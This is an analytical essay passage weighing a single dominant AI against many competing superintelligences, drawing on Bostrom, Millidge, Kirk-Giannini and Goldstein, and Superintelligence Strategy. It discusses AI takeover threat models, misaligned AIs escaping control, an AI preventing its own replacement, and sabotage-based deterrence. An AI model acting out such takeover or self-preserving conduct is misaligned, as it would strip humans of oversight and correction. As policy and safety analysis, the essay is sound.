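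To find out whether the conversation helped, the researchers altered a smaller model while it solved arithmetic puzzles, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4. Strengthening an internal feature linked to expressions of surprise like "Oh!" raised accuracy from 27.1 to 54.8 percent, and suppressing it lowered accuracy to 23.8 percent. In a separate experiment, small models that first trained on dialogues learned to solve the puzzles faster than models that first trained on monologues. One reached 40 percent accuracy when its monologue-trained counterpart was still at about 18 percent.

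The dialogue results are good evidence that a conversational style can help small models learn. The experiment with surprise is harder to interpret because strengthening the surprise feature also made the model check its work much more often. Strengthening a random conversational feature raised accuracy only about 4 points more than strengthening a random feature unrelated to conversation. Much of the gain may therefore come from stopping to check, which doesn't require several points of view. Kim and colleagues decline to say whether the text records a group at work or one mind imitating a group.

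### From many voices to divided power

Two members of that team drew a much larger conclusion in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, written with the theorist Benjamin Bratton (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026). They call the idea of one enormous mind improving itself to godlike intelligence "almost certainly wrong". They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social organization, such as language, writing and bureaucracy, rather than better individual brains. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand the economy those accounts made possible. Evans and his coauthors expect the next leap to come from billions of people working with even more AI agents, and they see the debates inside reasoning models as an early sign of it.

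Even if this account of how intelligence works is right, it doesn't follow that power will be divided. The voices in a model's reasoning may disagree, but they have no property, can't leave, and can't refuse to carry out the answer. By the test that Lee and colleagues propose, they are parts of one agent, because they have no objectives that they could pursue against the rest.

The historical argument has a similar gap. Writing and bureaucracy spread thinking across many people, but they also helped rulers tax and govern much larger territories. Evans and colleagues observe that a corporation or state can act as a unit that no individual member fully controls. An AI made up of a million debating agents could also act as such a unit. Bostrom's definition of a singleton explicitly allows for this kind of internal variety.

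Their view somewhat weakens the premise that one AI will get ahead. If progress depends on knowledge scattered among many people and organizations, a project that cuts itself off will fall behind, as Hanson argued when he said that useful tools need thousands of small insights. But the leader might recreate much of that variety in its own data centers. Evans and colleagues describe agents that split into copies, give each copy part of the problem, and recombine the results. If one company's AI can generate its own critics and specialists, it needs outsiders less, so the "society of thought" could make a single dominant AI more capable.

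Evans and colleagues also want governments to use AI systems to audit those of companies and of other branches of government, on the principle that "power must check power". The proposal is sensible, but it would hardly be necessary if plural intelligence kept power divided by itself. They worry that fear of a "monolithic singularity" will lead to policies against a technology that may never exist. They may be right that any superintelligence will think with many voices, but a government that wanted to prevent one AI from ruling the world would still have to worry about such a system.

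## Whether a single dominant AI would be desirable

People who doubt that one AI will take over the world could still wish that one would. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* observes that most scenarios in which powerful AI arrives within a few years are centralized, including the hopeful ones, in which AI companies work closely with a government or the government nationalizes them. A world with several superintelligences could also go very badly for people. Whether one dominant AI would be better than several depends on how likely each outcome is to go wrong and whether anyone could repair the damage.

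### What a single authority could prevent

Bostrom's main argument for a singleton is that a world with many independent powers at the top may be unable to solve certain problems, the most familiar being arms races. Two states may both prefer a world without some weapon, yet each builds it because it can't be sure the other won't. The race is expensive even if nobody uses the weapon, and it could end in extinction if the weapon is destructive enough. An authority that neither state could defy could forbid the weapon and inspect their laboratories. It could also stop AIs from going to war with each other and prevent anyone from acquiring technologies such as engineered diseases.

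Independent powers can also agree to ban a dangerous technology, but every one of them has to enforce the ban. If ten powers each have a 95 percent chance of enforcing it for a decade, and their chances are independent, there is only about a 60 percent chance that all ten will. This is probably the best argument for a singleton, because a single lapse with some technologies might kill everyone.

Bostrom also worries about a race to settle space, in which colonists use up resources to get ahead of competitors. He cites a model by Hanson that predicts this waste unless a singleton prevents it. Part of the case for wanting a singleton therefore comes from Hanson, who is a leading skeptic about one AI taking over.

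Bostrom also argues that a singleton could reduce inequality. If one state or small group reached superintelligence first, it might take nearly everything, whereas a singleton set up beforehand could divide the benefits more equally. This is a good reason to want a negotiated world authority, but it counts against letting an AI or its owners seize power. Bostrom recommends only a singleton "of a good type", and these arguments give no reason to think a good one is more likely than a bad one.

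### How competition could erode values

Competition could also change what the world's AIs care about. *Utopia in the fog* describes a "pure replicator", an agent that puts all its resources into surviving and reproducing, even if this causes continuous suffering. Its main advantage is that it spends none of them on making the world better.

A small advantage of this kind compounds. Suppose two groups of AIs start with equal resources. The first group reinvests all its gains and grows by 10 percent a year. The second spends a tenth of its gains on people, so it grows by 9 percent. The first group has 2.5 times as much as the second after 100 years, and 96 times as much after 500. The second group's share has then fallen from half to about 1 percent, although none of its members has become less generous. It is still far richer than when it started. The loss of share matters most if resources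 run out, or if the first group becomes strong enough to take what the second has.

A singleton could prevent this by changing which agents prosper, for example by taxing those that spend nothing on others. *Utopia in the fog* quotes Bostrom's proposal that a singleton modify "the fitness function for its internal ecology of agents". Millidge went further in *The singularity as cognitive decoupling* (2023), which argues that selfish replicators would eventually displace any AIs that people had managed to align. Evolution needs a population, variation and selection, so Millidge recommended keeping the number of AIs as small as possible. Millidge's ideal was an aligned singleton, followed by a handful of models running the whole economy.

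Dai came to a similar view by thinking about the pace of safety research. Suppose AI advances in bursts, each based on a new design. Careful developers have to learn how to control each design before they use it. Others deploy it immediately, either because they care only about the near future or because their goals are easy to explain to an AI. Someone who wants to fill the universe with pleasure, for example, has less to explain than someone who wants to preserve everything people value. The careful developers fall a little further behind with each burst. Even if the law protects what they already own, most new wealth goes to others. Dai thought only a singleton could prevent this.

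A critic conceded that a singleton could block reckless uses of AI, but pointed out that the same is true of any dangerous technology and doesn't rule out other solutions. Faster safety research might make careful developers' delays too short to matter. Developers who lose 5 percent of their share in each of 20 bursts keep 36 percent of it, while those who lose half a percent each time keep 90 percent.

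Another possible answer is for the generous AIs to delay their spending. In the example of the two groups, they could reinvest everything for 500 years, keep their half of all resources, and only then start spending on people. But they would have to be sure that their successors would still care about people after five centuries of rapid change. Checking this takes effort, and an AI that is happy with any powerful successor can skip it. The people who lived during those 500 years would also get nothing.

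Millidge has since become more hopeful about competition. In a talk at a workshop on the world after human-level AI, Millidge (2025) pointed out that many kinds of plankton coexist in the ocean, even though they compete fiercely for the same sunlight in much the same water. Friendship, curiosity and anger at cheats also evolved under competition, because groups that cooperate tend to defeat individuals who don't. AIs might develop similar values for the same reasons.

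Millidge lists conditions for this, including roughly equal power, gains from trade, and memories of who cheated. The agents must also be unable to calculate exactly when cheating would benefit them, since rules such as "don't steal" are shortcuts for agents that can't do this calculation. Superintelligences might not need such shortcuts.

The condition of equal power is the most worrying one for humans. AIs could treat each other very well while treating humans as humans treat chickens. In the nineteenth century, European powers divided most of Africa among themselves largely without fighting each other, and their cooperation did not protect Africans. Millidge's argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that competition would destroy all cooperative values, but a much weaker reason to expect AIs to extend those values to humans.

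### One mistake and nobody to correct it

If a singleton were bad, there would be no outside societies to limit the damage. Bostrom notes that when a state fails today, others may intervene, their technology may spread to it, and their success can inspire its people to demand reform. A good singleton might deliberately preserve a variety of societies within it, but they would survive only as long as it allowed them to, so this safeguard would be weakest under a bad singleton, when it was most needed.

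Millidge also argues that if the first superintelligence takes control permanently, its developers have to align it correctly on the first attempt. If many AIs follow one another, developers can study what went wrong with the first and do better with later ones. Almost nobody predicted today's language models, and Millidge thinks that alignment researchers in 2015 would almost certainly have failed if asked to align GPT-4 without seeing it or its predecessors. After a few years of trial and error, developers had methods that worked reasonably well.

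This argument is persuasive as long as people survive the early failures. Developers can learn from a weak AI with bad goals, but a superintelligent one might stop anyone from building its replacement. Having many AIs gives developers more attempts only if none of the flawed ones can take over or cause irreversible harm.

An AI could also faithfully pursue a mistaken ideal. A world authority founded in 1700 to enforce its founders' moral views would probably have protected slavery. In *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, Wu (2022) imagines people telling an AI that they want to be happy, and the AI keeping them happy with drugs. If that AI ruled the world, everyone would be drugged. If it were one of many, Wu argues, the others could punish it or shut it down, and it could harm only the people within its reach.

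Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* estimates that a near-best future is most likely with roughly 10,000 to 1 million powerholders, if they differ from each other about as much as two randomly chosen people do. An example helps explain why the number might be so large. Suppose only one person in 10,000 holds the moral view that turns out to be best. A ruler chosen at random has a 0.01 percent chance of holding it, while a random group of 10,000 has a 63 percent chance of including someone who does.

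The estimate concerns differences in values, not the number of machines, so a thousand AIs with identical goals would add almost no diversity, while a singleton that answered to a million people might be diverse enough. Forethought also leaves out other objections to concentrated power, such as that it is unfair and that coups tend to put the wrong people in charge. These objections would probably favor spreading power more widely.

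### Power without accountability

An AI that did exactly what its operators wanted could still be dangerous because of the power it would give them. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman make this argument to people who want the United States to build superintelligence first to protect democracy. If the AI could defeat every foreign army, whoever controlled it, perhaps a company, a project leader or part of the security services, would have the same advantage over the rest of the country. A coup would become much easier, and democracy would depend on the goodwill and competence of a few people.

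Katzke and Futerman suggest that an AI would have to put moral or constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, much as soldiers can refuse illegal orders. But an AI that can refuse a tyrant can also refuse an elected government, and somebody has to decide in advance which principles it will follow. *The Manhattan Trap* suggests that if nobody can place effective limits on such a system, the best possible result may be "enlightened despotism". Racing makes despotism harder to avoid, even if a democracy wins, because the winner would have built the AI quickly and in secret, without asking the public.

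This objection applies most directly to people who rule through AI. A misaligned AI that ruled for itself would be even less accountable, since voters could not remove it and it would not need anyone's labor or taxes. An aligned AI might choose to preserve elections, but people could not hold it to that choice.

### If each AI has a 10 percent chance of being aligned

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein prefer several superintelligences to one. In their example, each new superintelligence has a 10 percent chance of being aligned. If one defeats all the others, there is a 10 percent chance that the winner is aligned. If many survive, about a tenth of them will be aligned, and people will have some powerful advocates.

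With 100 AIs, the chance that none is aligned is 0.9 to the power of 100, or about 0.003 percent. This assumes that their chances are independent, which is unlikely if developers train their models in similar ways or steal each other's. If all 100 AIs share the same training flaw, they are either all aligned or all misaligned, and the chance that none is aligned is 90 percent, the same as with one AI.

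Reality would probably fall somewhere in between, but it could be close to the bad extreme. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that researchers have overlooked a problem that ruins every system, and that otherwise each system has an independent 50 percent chance of being aligned. Each AI still has a 10 percent chance overall, but even with many AIs, the chance that none is aligned is about 80 percent. Having many AIs protects people against accidents that affect one system at a time, but does very little about a mistake that every developer makes. Ten AIs built in very different ways might therefore be safer than 1,000 built in the same way.

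### Whether an aligned minority could protect anyone

One aligned AI is not much use if 99 others can overpower it. The table shows how likely people are to have enough aligned AIs among 100, depending on how many they need. It assumes that each AI's alignment is independent of the others'.

| Aligned AIs needed | Chance of having at least that many |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.997% |
| 5 | 98% |
| 10 | 55% |
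| 15 | 7% |
| 20 | 0.2% |

Suppose each AI has a 10 percent chance of being aligned, independently of the others. A single ruling AI would then have a 10 percent chance of being aligned, while in a world of 100 AIs, it is very likely that close to ten would be. The world of 100 AIs is therefore much safer if people need only five aligned AIs as allies, but more dangerous if they need 15.

How many AI allies people need depends partly on how the AIs form coalitions. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein point out that small states often gain influence by joining coalitions. If the misaligned AIs want different things, the aligned ones could support whichever group treats people best. Wu adds that an AI might prevent a rival from exterminating humanity just to stop that rival from becoming stronger, and quotes a Chinese proverb in which a snipe and a clam fight and a fisherman catches them both. Unlike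 the fisherman, however, people might be in danger from the fight. The 90 misaligned AIs could also make a deal that excluded the ten aligned ones and their human allies.

The balance between attack and defense matters even more. Millidge compares misaligned AIs to criminals, whom a society can tolerate in fairly large numbers as long as it can contain them. If defense is difficult, society might not be able to tolerate even a few. If each of the 90 misaligned AIs has a 1 percent chance of releasing a disease that the aligned ones can't stop, the chance that at least one does so is about 60 percent. Even a large aligned majority might then fail to protect people, which makes the case for a single authority much stronger.

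The choice also depends on what people want from the future. A guaranteed tenth of the solar system's resources would be more than enough for everyone now alive, so someone who mainly wants humanity to survive in comfort should prefer it to a 10 percent chance of getting everything. Someone who thinks value rises in proportion to resources should be indifferent between the two. *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* is closer to the second view, arguing that even if many people survived in comfortable retirement among the machines, most of the universe's potential value would probably be lost.

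### One gamble or a continuing risk

Wars between superintelligences could kill people who had no part in them. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that if such conflict were persistent enough, it might be safer to gamble once on a single ruling AI being aligned. They still prefer several AIs on balance, but they don't estimate how likely persistent conflict would be.

As a rough comparison, suppose that a world of several AIs has a 1 percent chance each year of a war that kills everyone, and that a single dominant AI would certainly kill everyone if it were misaligned.

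| Chance that a singleton is aligned | Years until war is as great a risk as the singleton |
|---|---|
| 10% | 229 |
| 50% | 69 |
| 90% | 10 |

The easier someone thinks alignment is, the more reason they therefore have to want a singleton rather than fear one. The table makes the singleton look somewhat better than it should, because it leaves out the chance that an aligned ruler stops being aligned. It may also exaggerate the risk of war, which might fall as AIs learned to bargain and verify agreements. But aligning each AI with its own owners would not prevent the owners from fighting.

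A race to build superintelligent AI is dangerous even before it produces one dominant AI or several. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn in *Superintelligence Strategy* that officials might accept a 10 percent or greater chance of losing control of their AI if the alternative was to fall behind a rival. If three countries each took an independent 10 percent risk, the chance that at least one lost control would be 27 percent. Hendrycks and colleagues call this "global Russian roulette". By comparison, before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three in a million chance of igniting the atmosphere.

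Countries race partly because the winner might become the only power, or because they fear that someone else will. So although a singleton would end races, which people often count as a disadvantage of having several powers, the prospect of a singleton also encourages them. If nobody could hope to dominate, coming second would be much less frightening, and developers could spend longer on safety.

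### The Multipolar Strategy

Hendrycks and colleagues reject what they call the Monopoly strategy, in which one project tries to gain lasting control of advanced AI. The best-known version is an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence. Satellites could easily find its buildings, and China would have reason to attack before the project succeeded or lost control of its AI. If the project succeeded, AI surveillance could help the winner create an "unshakable totalitarian regime".

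Their alternative, the Multipolar Strategy, has three parts:

- Deterrence: states threaten to sabotage any project that might bring one of them dominance, with methods that range from corrupting a training run to bombing a data center.
- Nonproliferation: they keep advanced chips and dangerous models away from terrorists and other rogue actors.
- Competitiveness: each state strengthens its own economy and armed forces, for example by making AI chips at home.

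"Superintelligence Strategy" calls the deterrence part of its plan Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. To make deterrence more stable, it recommends clear steps of escalation, data centers far from cities, and more openness about what those data centers do.

Threatening to sabotage rival states' AI projects addresses the danger that one state will use AI to dominate the others, and it might slow a reckless race. But a state might mistake an ordinary project for a bid for power, or miss a real one. An attack on a data center could also start the war that the threat was meant to prevent.

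Despite its name, the strategy is of little use for predicting what a world with many superintelligences would be like, because it relies on human governments stopping each other's most dangerous projects before anyone loses control. If it failed and several superintelligences escaped, their goals and relative strength would matter much more than the policies of the states that built them.

### Shared rules and several enforcers

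Several powers could also agree on a few rules and enforce them together. They might ban attacks and engineered diseases, allow inspectors into data centers, and require every AI to spend a minimum amount on people. The last rule would directly address the erosion of values. If both groups of AIs in the earlier example had to spend a tenth of their gains on people, both would grow by 9 percent a year and the generous group would keep its half.

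In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman argue that states could agree on restraint because the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma, meaning that each side prefers to hold back as long as it believes the other will. They therefore recommend ways to verify that nobody is secretly building a superintelligence. Such an agreement might work among governments that could lose everything in a race, but an AI confident of winning would have less reason to join it.

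Whether such an arrangement is a singleton depends on how much it controls and whether a member can defy it. Suppose five equally strong powers enforce the rules, and four will always act against a fifth that breaks them. No single member could then successfully defy the rules. If the rules also covered matters such as taxation and territory, the five together would probably be a singleton by Bostrom's definition. They would not be a singleton if the rules banned only a few weapons, or if two members could leave and defend themselves. Bostrom's own example of a shared moral code counts only if the code is prescriptive enough to coordinate the whole world's behavior.

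How the enforcers make decisions matters more than what they are called. Any body strong enough to stop every violator is also strong enough to abuse its power. Suppose each of the five enforcers has an independent 10 percent chance of being corrupt. If all five must agree before acting, there is only a 0.001 percent chance that all are corrupt and can abuse their power, but a 41 percent chance that at least one is corrupt and can block enforcement. If three votes are enough, the chance that corrupt members control the decision is about 0.9 percent, compared with 10 percent for a single enforcer.

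Majority rule therefore looks much safer than a single ruler or a system of vetoes, provided the enforcers don't share a flaw. If they were five copies of one AI, the chance that corrupt members controlled the decision would return to 10 percent. A power that expected to be outvoted would also be reluctant to give up its veto, as the failure of the Baruch Plan suggests.
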